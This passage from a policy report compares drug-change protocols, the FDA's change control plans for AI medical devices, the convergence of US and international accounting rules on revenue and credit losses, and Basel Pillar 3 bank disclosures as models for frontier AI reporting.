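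Like other ICH guidelines, Q12 did not change regional law. When it was published, EU regulators noted that established conditions did not fit the existing EU law on changes to medicines, so a company could not assume that regulators everywhere would accept the same list of established conditions.

ICH's draft revision of its quality guideline, *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2025), known as M4Q(R2), would give this information a fixed place in the dossier. A "core quality information" section in Module 2 would hold everything a company must keep up to date under regional rules on changes, and Module 3 would hold the supporting data. Another section could include a summary of changes, the approved list of established conditions and any change protocols. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 14 May 2025. The final text and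 regional adoption are still to come.

M4Q(R2) would make changes easier to find and review, but ICH wrote that Module 2.3 "does not supersede regional post approval change requirements".

### Why one change can take years

Quality managers in the drug industry commonly estimate that it takes three to five years for every regulator to approve one significant manufacturing change to a drug sold worldwide. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured average, and it comes from companies that would like lighter rules. It is plausible, though, because the waiting times add up. The FDA aims to decide within four months on most manufacturing changes that need prior approval, and the standard EU timetable for a major change is 60 days plus any time the company takes to answer questions. Some other countries won't start their review until a larger regulator has approved the change, and a few rounds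 of this can take years.

Meanwhile the company has to make the drug both the old and the new way, and keep track of which batches it may sell where. This can discourage improvements. A better purity test may not seem worth introducing if the company has to run the old one beside it for four years. The common format could not remove this delay, because each regulator still decides for itself.

A change protocol, which ICH calls a post-approval change management protocol, lets the regulator make part of its decision about a change earlier. It works in two stages. If a company expects to open a second factory, it first sends the regulator a plan that describes the move, the risks, the tests it will run and the results that would count as success. For example, three batches from the new factory might have to stay within set impurity limits. The regulator reviews the plan and approves it.

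Once the factory is ready, the company runs the tests. If all three batches pass, it reports the results in a lower risk category than the move would otherwise need, perhaps with a 30-day notice instead of a full approval. If any batch fails, the company can't use the protocol and has to go through the normal process. The regulator does much of its review before the company needs an answer. But each regulator has to approve the protocol separately, so it helps most where many regulators accept the same one.

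### Planned changes to AI medical devices

The FDA has taken this idea further for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads X-rays. Manufacturers often want to retrain the AI model on new data. Without an agreed plan, each significant update would need a new marketing submission, which is the application to sell a device. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorised predetermined change control plans. If the FDA authorises such a plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission. The manufacturer records the changes in its own quality system, whereas a drug company with a change protocol normally still has to report the results.

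The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the three parts of the previous version, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) set out in a summary:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve.
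- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The protocol should cover data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself, including how users will learn of it. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. Updates may be automatic, although the FDA suggests clear limits on how far they can go.

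One of its hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects instability about as well as the original. The retrained version passes the agreed tests, so the manufacturer does not need to make a new submission.

In a second scenario, retraining leaves the false alarms and the detection rate unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts and wants to advertise this. The plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. General-purpose models often gain abilities that nobody planned, which is one reason to doubt that such plans would suit frontier developers.

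A change can also fall outside a plan without giving the device any new ability. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. A manufacturer that departs from the plan and sells the device anyway may face legal action, including seizure of the product.

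The rules also guard against gradual drift from what the FDA has reviewed. Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's maker must compare it with the older device as the FDA originally reviewed it, without any updates made under the plan. The maker can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

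Under the FDA's arrangement, a document the agency has reviewed, with test results attached, defines which changes are permitted and which count as new, whereas the US state AI laws leave that to the developer's own framework. The FDA's arrangement works because the agency can refuse to authorise the device or the plan, a power that frontier AI regulators lack before a release.

Other device regulators are taking up the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how agencies can adopt these plans and what manufacturers should put in them (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). Later that month the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Every example in the FDA's 2024 guidance was a device with a narrow medical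 task, for which the manufacturer could say in advance what a better version would do.

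## How US and international accounting rules converged, and where they stopped

Drug regulators agreed on the order of a dossier and on much of the evidence behind it, but each still made its own approval decision. Accounting standard setters tried to go further and write common rules, under which a company would report the same profit in New York and in Frankfurt. They succeeded for some parts of the accounts, but after several years of trying they failed to agree on rules for loans, which typically make up 60% to 70% of a bank's assets. Meanwhile, the US regulator had decided to accept foreign companies' accounts despite the remaining differences.

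### Two rulebooks

Listed US companies use Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, enforces them. Most other large markets use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB cannot impose its rules on companies, so it depends on governments to adopt them. In 2002 the EU decided to require IFRS for its listed companies from 2005, and many countries followed. In the Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013), Paul Pacter, a former IASB member, put the number of countries requiring IFRS or a word-for-word equivalent at roughly 100.

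The same business can report different profits under US GAAP and IFRS. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a new engine. Under US GAAP, it generally deducts the whole sum from that year's profit. Under IFRS, once the project passes certain tests, the company records further development costs as an asset and spreads them over later years. If $6 million qualifies, its first-year profit before tax is $6 million higher under IFRS.

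Until 2007, a foreign company that listed its shares in the United States and reported under IFRS had to publish a reconciliation. This schedule adjusted the company's IFRS profit and shareholders' equity, item by item, to what they would have been under US GAAP. The engine maker would have subtracted its $6 million in this schedule.

### From Norwalk to the joint projects

On 18 September 2002, FASB and the IASB met at Norwalk and agreed on a short memorandum, *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002). They pledged to use their "best efforts" to make their existing standards fully compatible as soon as practicable, and to coordinate later work to keep them compatible. According to Pacter, people generally took "fully compatible" to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. The memorandum set no final deadline and gave nobody the power to settle disagreements.

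If one board had the clearly better standard, the other was to adopt it, and if both standards were poor, the boards would write a new one together. According to IAS Plus' *Updated IASB-FASB convergence agreement*, they shifted towards joint drafting in 2006 because they saw little point in removing differences between two standards that both needed significant improvement.

Convergence worked well when one board copied the other's standard. The IASB issued a standard on measuring fair value that matched FASB's almost word for word, and adopted FASB's standard on reporting business segment results with minor changes. FASB also adopted IASB rules, for instance the requirement that companies restate earlier years' accounts after a voluntary change of accounting policy. But in the Journal of Accountancy's *Results of Convergence* (2013), Pacter rated more than a third of 37 topics as not converged,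 including development costs, joint ventures and pensions. Several projects had stalled before either board wrote a standard. Pacter called these ratings subjective, and had an interest in them as a former IASB member who wanted countries to adopt IFRS outright.

### Revenue, where they agreed

The boards' main success was a common standard on revenue, issued in May 2014. It tells a company when to record revenue and how much. The company identifies the contract and the separate things it has promised, works out the price, divides the price among the promises, and records each part as revenue when it fulfills that promise.

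For example, a phone company charges $1,200 for a two-year contract that includes a handset. Sold separately, the handset would cost $300 and the service $1,200, or $1,500 in all. The handset makes up a fifth of that total, so the company records a fifth of the contract price, $240, when it delivers the handset. It records the other $960 as it provides the service, at $40 a month. An American and a German phone company with the same contract should report the same revenue each month.

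US GAAP had accumulated separate revenue rules for many industries, while IFRS offered little guidance on complicated contracts, so both boards could gain from starting again. They published a joint draft with nearly identical wording in 2010 and a revised one in 2011.

Shared wording did not guarantee that the results would stay the same. FASB's chairman, Leslie Seidman, warned in December 2012 that FASB sometimes saw a need to interpret a standard when the IASB did not. According to FM magazine's *Accounting standard-setters’ union fragile amid US indecision on IFRS* (2012), Seidman wanted an agreed procedure for such questions so that the revenue standards would not diverge. Common rules and common formats both need continuing joint maintenance, but disputes over a format concern headings and file types rather than anyone's profit.

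### Credit losses, where they did not

Banks know that some borrowers will not repay, so they deduct an allowance for credit losses from the value of their loans. Any increase in the allowance lowers their profit. Before the financial crisis of the late 2000s, both US and international rules required banks to wait for objective evidence of a loss before recognizing it. Critics said this had delayed the recognition of losses that banks could see coming, and both boards agreed to base the allowance on expected losses instead.

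The IASB and FASB also agreed that a bank should estimate expected losses from past experience, current conditions and supportable forecasts. They could not agree on how much of the expected loss a bank should record on the day it makes a loan. The IASB's standard, IFRS 9 (2014), calls for the loss expected from defaults in the next 12 months, as long as the loan's credit risk has not increased significantly since the bank made it. FASB's rule (2016) calls for the loss expected over the loan's whole life.

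Take a $1,000 loan with a 1% chance of default within a year and a 5% chance over its life. If the borrower defaults, the bank expects to lose 40% of the loan. The allowance is the amount of the loan times the chance of default times the share lost, and this example ignores the discounting of future losses. Suppose that the borrower later gets into difficulty and the chance of default over the remaining life rises to 15%:

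| | IFRS 9 | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,000 × 1% × 40% = $4 | $1,000 × 5% × 40% = $20 |
| After the borrower's credit worsens significantly | $1,000 × 15% × 40% = $60 | $1,000 × 15% × 40% = $60 |

The two banks hold the same loan, use the same forecasts and expect the same eventual loss, yet one initially sets aside five times as much as the other. Once the loan has deteriorated, both allowances are $60, but the bank that started with less makes a much bigger jump to get there. Actual figures would differ somewhat because IFRS 9 requires discounting, while the US rule also permits simpler methods.

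A difference of $16 on a $1,000 loan can add up to a large share of a bank's equity. *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* (Hashim et al., 2016) reported that performing loans, roughly those being repaid as agreed, typically exceed five times equity at US banks and ten times equity at banks in other developed countries. If every performing loan had the same $16 difference per $1,000, the total would be 8% of equity at five times and 16% at ten. Real gaps should usually be smaller, since many loans have little time left to run and the two rules treat those almost alike.

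The argument between the boards was about what a lender's interest rate pays for. O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li (2018), in *Accounting for credit losses*, illustrate it with two-year loans totalling 1,000 units, on which borrowers owe 10% interest. The bank expects to collect 100 after one year and only 1,058.40 after two, instead of the 1,100 due, which gives it a true return of 8%. It charged 10% because it expected some losses, so the loans are worth the 1,000 it lent. But if it discounts the money it expects to receive at the contractual 10%, the result is

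100 / 1.10 + 1,058.40 / 1.10² = 965.62.

The bank would report a loss of 34.38 on the day it made a fairly priced loan. Opponents of this "day-1 loss" say it counts expected defaults twice, once in the reduced payments and again in the higher discount rate. The IASB originally wanted banks to recognise these losses gradually, alongside the interest that compensates for them.

FASB cared more about whether the allowance would cover the losses. A lifetime figure is easy to explain, and it prevents a bank from managing its earnings by choosing when a loan moves from the 12-month group to the lifetime group. But two FASB members dissented from the final rule, partly because they knew of no other area where a company records an immediate loss on an asset bought or made at a market price.

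### Why agreement failed

For a while the boards had an agreement, or something close to one. After each had published its own proposal, they put forward a joint compromise in January 2011, and later that year they developed a model with three groups of loans. The IASB accepted a 12-month allowance for the healthiest group, even though it produced a small day-1 loss, partly in the hope of keeping FASB's support. FASB withdrew in August 2012 because it had heard complaints that the model was hard to understand and it objected to using two different measures. The IASB still kept the 12-month figure in IFRS 9, because finding a better one would have meant further delay.

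The boards had different constituencies. O'Hanlon and colleagues analysed comment letters on the 2011 compromise from 111 respondents outside the United States and 72 inside it. Of the non-US respondents, 76% at least partly supported spreading expected losses on healthy loans over time, compared with 26% of the US respondents. Some of this difference may reflect what each group's own board had originally proposed.

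Yet when FASB proposed full lifetime allowances, 85% of 305 US respondents objected, including 99% of the community banks and credit unions. Many worried that it would be difficult to forecast so far ahead, and small lenders also worried about the effect on the capital that bank regulators require. FASB kept the lifetime requirement, but later explained that a bank could use historical losses for years it could not reasonably forecast.

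A better explanation is probably that, under the old rules, US banks had relied much more than European banks on the assumption that some losses had already happened but had not yet come to light. A shared model might therefore have raised allowances elsewhere while lowering them in the United States. FASB would have had trouble defending such a reduction after a crisis that critics blamed partly on late recognition of losses. The US Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, expected FASB's approach to raise US allowances by perhaps 30% to 50%.

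FM magazine's *Convergence unachieved after IASB publishes financial instruments standard* (2014) reports that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, urged the boards in July 2013 to meet again and find a common answer, and that the Financial Stability Board repeated the call in September. But neither body could order the boards to compromise, and governments also wanted the old method replaced quickly. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Financial reporting* (2014), the IASB's vice-chairman, Ian Mackintosh, described how the boards reached agreement on parts of the financial instruments project, "only to see that agreement melt away".

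The two boards also worked within different legal systems. Seidman said that the United States, with its more litigious culture, needed more precise guidance than the IASB's broad principles provided. The IASB had to write standards that the EU and many other jurisdictions would adopt, and the European Parliament decided to examine the credit-loss split as part of the EU's approval of IFRS 9.

The SEC could have ended the problem for listed companies by moving them all to IFRS. In February 2010 it directed its staff to study the question. Their 127-page report, released in July 2012, made no recommendation, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC report offers detailed look at IFRS* (2012). The staff considered IFRS generally high in quality but found gaps, for example on insurance and mining. They also worried that the IASB's parent, the IFRS Foundation, still relied heavily on money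 from large accounting firms. Contributions came from fewer than 30 countries, although more than 100 used IFRS on some basis.

Adopting IFRS would also have caused problems under other US laws. Some US companies value their inventory using a method called LIFO, which assumes that they sell the newest items first. Suppose a shop buys one lamp for $10 and an identical one for $12, then sells one for $15. Under LIFO, its profit is $3. If it assumes that it sold the older lamp, its profit is $5. IFRS forbids LIFO, but US tax law requires a company that uses LIFO for tax to use it in its published accounts too. Switching to IFRS could therefore have raised a company's tax bill unless Congress changed the law.

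Reluctance to hand over authority mattered at least as much. Accounting Today's *SEC Releases Staff Report on IFRS Work Plan* noted that the SEC staff found little support early on for simply declaring the IASB's standards authoritative in the United States. Most commenters preferred to have FASB examine and endorse each international standard, with the power to make changes. This would have kept the final decision in the United States, but new differences could have appeared whenever FASB changed a standard. The IFRS Foundation published an 84-page response arguing that the obstacles could be overcome, but US companies still cannot choose IFRS for their SEC filings.

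### What the SEC did instead

By then, the SEC had removed much of the duplication for foreign companies. In November 2007 it decided to stop requiring those that use IFRS as issued by the IASB to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. The final rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), requires a company to state explicitly that it complies with that version of IFRS, and its auditor to confirm this without qualification. A company that uses a national adaptation of IFRS must still reconcile its accounts if they depart from the IASB's version.

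The SEC recognized the international rules without merging them with the US ones. It acknowledged that the two systems gave different results, wrote that they could "co-exist" in US markets, and explicitly declined to wait for a particular degree of convergence. The engine maker could now file its higher IFRS profit in New York without the $6 million adjustment, while an American competitor still had to deduct the full $10 million.

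About 125 people and organisations had commented on the proposal, and they disagreed about whether investors would miss the reconciliation. Novartis and Nokia said analysts rarely asked about theirs. Some investor groups replied that it revealed large differences in profit they would not otherwise have noticed. Both could be true, since a reconciliation may contain important information that few people read.

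*The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"* (Henry, Lin and Yang, 2009) compared reconciliations from 75 European companies for 2004 to 2006. The differences between IFRS and US GAAP figures narrowed over the period but remained, and profit was more often higher under IFRS. The reconciliations therefore still disclosed differences when the SEC abolished them.

*Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) compared market measures for affected foreign companies before and after the change. It found no evidence that their shares became harder to trade or that their cost of equity rose, and the companies did not appear to compensate by volunteering more information. This is fairly good evidence against a large loss to investors. It cannot exclude a small one, particularly because the rule took effect in March 2008, when the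 financial crisis was moving markets far more than an accounting change could. The companies also had US listings, and analysts tend to follow such companies closely, so investors had other ways to learn about them.

### Recognition can be withdrawn

The SEC made this change by amending its own rules and could reverse it the same way, without a treaty or an act of Congress. It also tied its decision to the IASB remaining an independent standard setter with secure funding, and to the two boards continuing to work towards convergence. Like an equivalence clause in an AI law, the arrangement depends on continued confidence in another body's rules.

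Paul Atkins, now chairman of the SEC, questioned that confidence in a speech in Paris in September 2025. The IFRS Foundation has had to fund two boards since 2021, when it created a second one to write sustainability standards, and Atkins argued that accounting should come first. If the IASB did not receive full and stable funding, he said, one premise of the 2007 decision might no longer hold and the SEC might need a "retrospective review", according to Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*. Atkins was an SEC commissioner in 2007 and had spoken in favour of dropping the reconciliation as part of "mutual recognition" with Europe, according to IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007).

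The Foundation replied that it was halfway through a two-year programme to develop a long-term funding strategy (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility*). In August 2026 it announced plans to strengthen both boards (Cohn, 2026, *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*). The SEC does not seem to have started the review that Atkins mentioned. When SEC staff met an audit industry task force on international reporting in 2026, the topics listed in Deloitte's *CAQ Releases IPTF Meeting Highlights* were about applying existing requirements, including those for a new IFRS standard on presentation, and did not include bringing back the reconciliation.

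Atkins questioned the premise about funding, but the expectation of further convergence has arguably fared worse. In 2007 the SEC gave weight to the boards' joint commitment to convergence and expected the process to continue. By 2012 the IASB's chairman, Hans Hoogervorst, was saying that the era of convergence was coming to an end, and the two boards then adopted different credit-loss standards. The SEC left its recognition of IFRS accounts in place throughout. Its conditions give it grounds to reconsider the rule, and it decides when to use them. If it withdrew that recognition, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto, which file IFRS accounts in the United States, would have to start calculating US figures again.

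### The case for competing standards

Some accounting scholars doubted that a single rulebook was the right goal. Dye and Sunder, in *Why Not Allow FASB and IASB Standards to Compete in the U.S.?* (2001), proposed letting American companies choose between US and international standards. A standard setter with a monopoly sees only the consequences of the rule it picked. When two rules are in use, standard setters can also see which one companies choose and how investors respond. Competition would limit the damage from a bad standard, because companies could switch to the other, and would make it harder for an interest group to get its way by lobbying one board. A company could also inform investors about itself by choosing the stricter rules.

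Companies allowed to choose their accounting rules might pick whichever made them look best. Dye and Sunder answered that investors would pay less for the shares of companies with uninformative accounts, which gives managers a reason to choose informative rules. This is plausible for large companies with many analysts. It is less convincing where investors cannot tell how much of a difference in profit comes from the rules, and some investors told the SEC they would struggle to tell without the reconciliation.

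The counterargument is that two rulebooks make more work for everyone who reads accounts. An analyst comparing a bank in New York with one in London has to adjust for the difference between $4 and $20 across millions of loans, often without knowing the default probabilities behind either figure. In 2007, FASB itself told the SEC that investors would be better served if all US public companies used the standards of a single global standard setter, and that an improved version of IFRS was the best way to get there.

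The SEC's decision created a limited form of the competition Dye and Sunder had in mind, since foreign companies in the US market may choose between the rulebooks but domestic companies may not. The credit-loss split is closer to a natural experiment. Banks have applied IFRS 9 since 2018, and large US banks began applying the American rule in 2020. Researchers can compare how early allowances rose under each rule and how close they came to the losses that followed. The comparison is hard to interpret because the pandemic arrived within weeks of the US rule and American banks may keep loans on their books for less time than banks elsewhere. But loans eventually default or get repaid, so both boards can check their rules against the results. Two governments with different tests for catastrophic AI risk would seldom get such results, so they would have less to learn from keeping their rules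 separate.

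## Bank reporting under the Basel standards

When a bank sets aside more for credit losses, its equity falls. Supervisors require banks to fund part of their lending with equity, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything, so the $16 gap between the US and international allowances on a new $1,000 loan matters to supervisors as well as to investors. Supervisors have got further than the accounting boards in writing common rules and have also agreed on common templates for reporting the results. Two banks can still fill in the same template correctly and enter different figures for the same loans.

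### Standards without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It writes international standards on bank capital, but under its charter its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members' commitment to put the standards into their own rules, much as ICH does with drug guidelines.

India's central bank requires Indian banks to disclose key figures in a template that repeats the Basel Committee's almost word for word. TaxGuru's *RBI Revises Pillar 3 Disclosure Rules to Strengthen Banking Transparency* (2026) reproduces the rules. Without such a national rule, a bank has no legal duty to use the Committee's template.

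The standards have three parts, which the Committee calls pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital requirements. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank and can demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their capital and risks, so that investors can compare banks and charge the riskier ones more for funding.

A bank publishes its Pillar 3 report, but it sends its supervisory return to the regulator, which usually keeps it confidential. The return contains much more detail and can lead to questions or an inspection. Many figures in the two documents come from the same calculation, so a bank may report its total capital in both. In frontier AI, the states' transparency reports resemble Pillar 3 reports, while the EU's Model Report and the states' internal-use summaries are closer to supervisory returns.

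The Basel Committee's *Definitions and applications* also requires a bank's board to approve a disclosure policy and at least one senior officer to attest in writing that the bank followed it. The bank or its supervisor must keep an archive of past public reports online. In exceptional cases a bank may withhold a confidential item, but it must then give more general information on the subject and explain the omission.

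### A fixed template and a flexible table

Template KM1, "Key metrics", is the one most readers of a Pillar 3 report see first. Every internationally active bank publishes it each quarter, with one column for the current quarter and four for the quarters before. The Basel Committee's *Overview of risk management, key prudential metrics and RWA* sets out its 20 numbered rows, some with lettered variants:

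| Rows | What the bank enters |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Capital, under three definitions. The narrowest, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), is mostly shareholders' money and retained profit |
| 4 | Total risk-weighted assets, a measure of how much risk the bank has taken on |
| 5–7 | Each kind of capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets |
| 8–12 | Extra capital the bank must hold above the minimum, and how much it has left to meet it |
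| 13–14 | A second capital ratio that ignores differences in risk |
| 15–17 | Cash and easily sold assets, compared with the money that could leave the bank in a crisis |
| 18–20 | Stable funding, compared with what the bank needs |

The format is fixed. A bank may delete a row that does not apply to it or add rows with more detail, but it must not renumber the others. Row 4 of KM1 therefore shows total risk-weighted assets in every report. The Committee also lists cells in different templates that must match. For example, row 4 of KM1 must equal row 29 of template OV1, which breaks the total down by type of risk. A computer can check this without any other information about the bank.

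In Table OVA, "Bank risk management approach", the bank describes once a year, in its own words, how its business creates risk, who is responsible for managing that risk, how the bank measures it and what it tells the board. The bank must also cover its risk culture, stress tests and ways of reducing risk. The table's format is flexible, so the bank may choose its own layout as long as the information is comparable in detail to what the Committee asks for.

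According to the Basel Committee's *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015), the financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that disclosures under the earlier rules did not let investors assess a bank's capital and compare it with that of its peers. The Committee therefore made fixed templates mandatory for figures essential to analysing capital requirements. It allowed a flexible format for useful but less central information, so that managers could explain their own bank's situation. Managers may also add commentary to a fixed template, and the Committee expects them to explain any significant change in the figures reported in KM1, the key metrics template.

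It makes sense to fix the format for figures and leave it flexible for descriptions. If every bank laid out its capital ratios differently, investors would waste time finding them, but if banks had to describe their risk culture in a standard set of boxes, they would probably give standard answers. A frontier AI framework is much like table OVA, since each developer describes its own methods under prescribed topics. Frontier AI has no equivalent of KM1 because there are no agreed quantities for developers to report.

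The Committee now wants computers to be able to collect the figures directly. Its consultation *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025), which closed in March 2026, counted 82 templates and tables in the standard, 15 of which contain only text. Banks would have to publish at least 60 of the other 67 in a machine-readable format. The Committee proposed to leave the text as searchable PDFs, because early feedback suggested that structuring it would be cumbersome for banks and of limited value to readers. The same reasoning would apply to most of what frontier developers now file, which is also text. The Committee does not appear to have issued a final standard yet.

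### What row 4 measures

Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. Suppose a bank holds 100 in government bonds with a weight of 0%, 100 in mortgages at 35% and 100 in company loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 35 + 100 = 135. If it has capital of 13.5, its capital ratio is 10%, although its capital is 4.5% of its total assets.

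Banks can determine the weights in two main ways. Under the standardised approach, the rules set them. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission estimates how likely each borrower is to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if that happened. It then enters these estimates into the Committee's formula.

Small differences in the estimates can considerably change how much capital a bank needs. Suppose two banks each hold a loan of 100 to the same large company, with two and a half years to run and an expected loss of 45% if the company defaults. If one bank puts the chance of default within a year at 0.5%, the formula gives risk-weighted assets of about 70. If the other puts it at 1%, the formula gives about 92. Both banks have followed the rules, but the more optimistic one needs about a quarter less capital for the loan.

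National rules add further differences. In its consultation on machine-readable reports, the Committee acknowledged that total risk-weighted assets can be "economically different across countries", but proposed using the same label for the figure everywhere. It also proposed publishing a table comparing national reporting items, but did not intend to harmonize them further. Row 13 of KM1, the total exposure behind the second capital ratio, may be a quarter-end figure or an average, depending on local rules. Row 1 depends partly on accounting, so a bank using the US allowance could report $16 less capital for the same new $1,000 loan, before tax and other adjustments.

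### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

A reader comparing two banks' Pillar 3 reports cannot easily tell whether one has safer loans or more optimistic estimates. In 2013 the Committee tried to separate the two by having 32 major international banks assess a common hypothetical portfolio. It collected their estimates for the same governments, banks and companies, so differences in the results could not come from differences in the borrowers. The Committee also examined supervisory data on the actual assets of more than 100 major banks.

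According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how likely borrowers were to default and how much would be lost if they did. For some outliers, these differences could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, but most banks fell within a narrower range.

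The outliers could report very different capital ratios for the same loans. With capital of 10, a ratio of 12% implies risk-weighted assets of about 83, and a ratio of 8% implies 125. The stricter bank's figure is 50% larger than the more lenient one's, and a reader couldn't tell why from either bank's KM1.

Banks' estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The Committee suggested that scarce data was one reason. Governments and large banks rarely default, so lenders have few past losses on which to base their estimates. The exercise left out household loans, for which banks have many more defaults to study, so the spread it found may not be typical of everything a bank holds. It also could not show which bank was right. AI developers have even fewer catastrophes to learn from, and might likewise agree on which model is more dangerous but not on how dangerous it is.

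The data on actual assets were more reassuring because most of the variation in average risk weights came from broad differences in what the banks owned, as the Committee intended. Differences in bank and supervisory practice still had a material effect, however, and Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, said that the "considerable variation observed warrants further attention".

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common reporting rules for banks, makes a similar comparison every year. In its exercise for 2020, the fundamentals again explained most of the variation in risk weights. These comparisons let supervisors find a bank whose estimates are out of line, which they could not do from the public templates alone.

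### A floor under the models

The final part of the Basel III reforms, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, limits how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. A bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets under the standardised approaches. Its total cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standardised figure. The Committee calls this limit the output floor:

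risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled figure) and (72.5% × standardised figure).

Suppose a bank has CET1 capital of 10. Its models put risk-weighted assets at 80, which gives a ratio of 10 / 80 = 12.5%. The standardised figure is 120, so the floor is 0.725 × 120 = 87. The bank must use 87, and its ratio falls to 10 / 87 = 11.5%. Once the floor applies in full, it would report:

| Template and row | Entry |
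|---|---|
| OV1, row 26: level of the floor | 72.5% |
| OV1, row 28: adjustment for the floor | 7 |
| OV1, row 29, and KM1, row 4: total risk-weighted assets | 87 |
| KM1, row 4a: total before the floor | 80 |
| KM1, row 5: CET1 ratio | 11.5% |
| KM1, row 5b: CET1 ratio before the floor | 12.5% |

The floor narrows the differences between banks but does not remove them. A second bank with the same loans and the same capital might model its risk-weighted assets at 100. That figure is above the floor of 87, so the bank's ratio stays at 10%. The gap between the two banks' ratios shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5.

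Because the standardised weights are crude, a bank with unusually safe loans can fairly object that the floor makes it hold capital against risk it has not taken. A bank bound by the floor also gains less from measuring its own risks carefully. But the floor still lets banks use their own models, while limiting how much they can lower their capital requirements by being too optimistic. Supervisors may take years to detect that optimism, especially where defaults are rare.

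The Basel Committee also required banks to disclose modelled results alongside those from the full standardised approaches, so readers can see both the 80 and the 120. The comparison gives every bank's own estimate a common point of reference, though it does not show which figure is closer to the truth. That common reference may be the most useful feature of the regime for anyone designing a frontier AI filing.

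### Checking each country's rules

The Basel Committee runs a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check whether members have put its standards into their rules on time and without weakening them. The *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* lists a level playing field for internationally active banks among the programme's aims. In one part of the programme, members report their own progress. In the other, assessors compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, and the Committee publishes a grade.

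These reviews focus on whether the rules are complete and consistent with the standard. The Basel Committee explains that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank review supervisory practice more broadly in a separate programme. A country can therefore earn a good grade for its rules even if its banks' estimates vary widely. The 2013 exercise was valuable because it examined the figures themselves.

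A poor grade is embarrassing but carries no penalty. In December 2014 the Committee graded US capital rules "largely compliant", its second-highest grade, and EU rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest. The EU received that grade partly because it exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives traded with many non-financial companies, and it has kept the exemption.

Basel's rules are a minimum and countries may also set stricter ones, so even full compliance would not produce the same requirement everywhere. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, notes that this lets authorities adapt requirements to their own banking sectors but makes capital requirements harder to compare. It may also have contributed to complaints that some countries' banks compete on better terms than others.

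Nine years after the Committee agreed the final Basel III reforms, the major jurisdictions are still at different stages. The EU has applied most of them, along with the related disclosure requirements, since January 2025, according to PwC's *EBA finalises its Disclosure Package*. In 2025 the EU postponed the new rules on market risk to January 2027. The UK's rules start on 1 January 2027, except those on internal models for market risk, which start a year later, according to the news site FIN.

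The United States has yet to finish its rules. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that three federal agencies in March dropped a contested 2023 proposal and issued new ones. The 2023 version might have raised capital requirements by up to 20%, while the new plan would lower them by about 5%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the new plan sets no compliance date, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to secure resources for the work.

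EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, aimed to finish by the end of the year.

The timetable alone can change the figure in row 4. The EU is phasing in the output floor, which stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. For the bank in the example, 55% of 120 is 66, which is below its modelled figure of 80, so in 2026 it would still report a ratio of 12.5%. The floor would not affect the bank until 2029, when the percentage reaches 70%.

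### Reporting once

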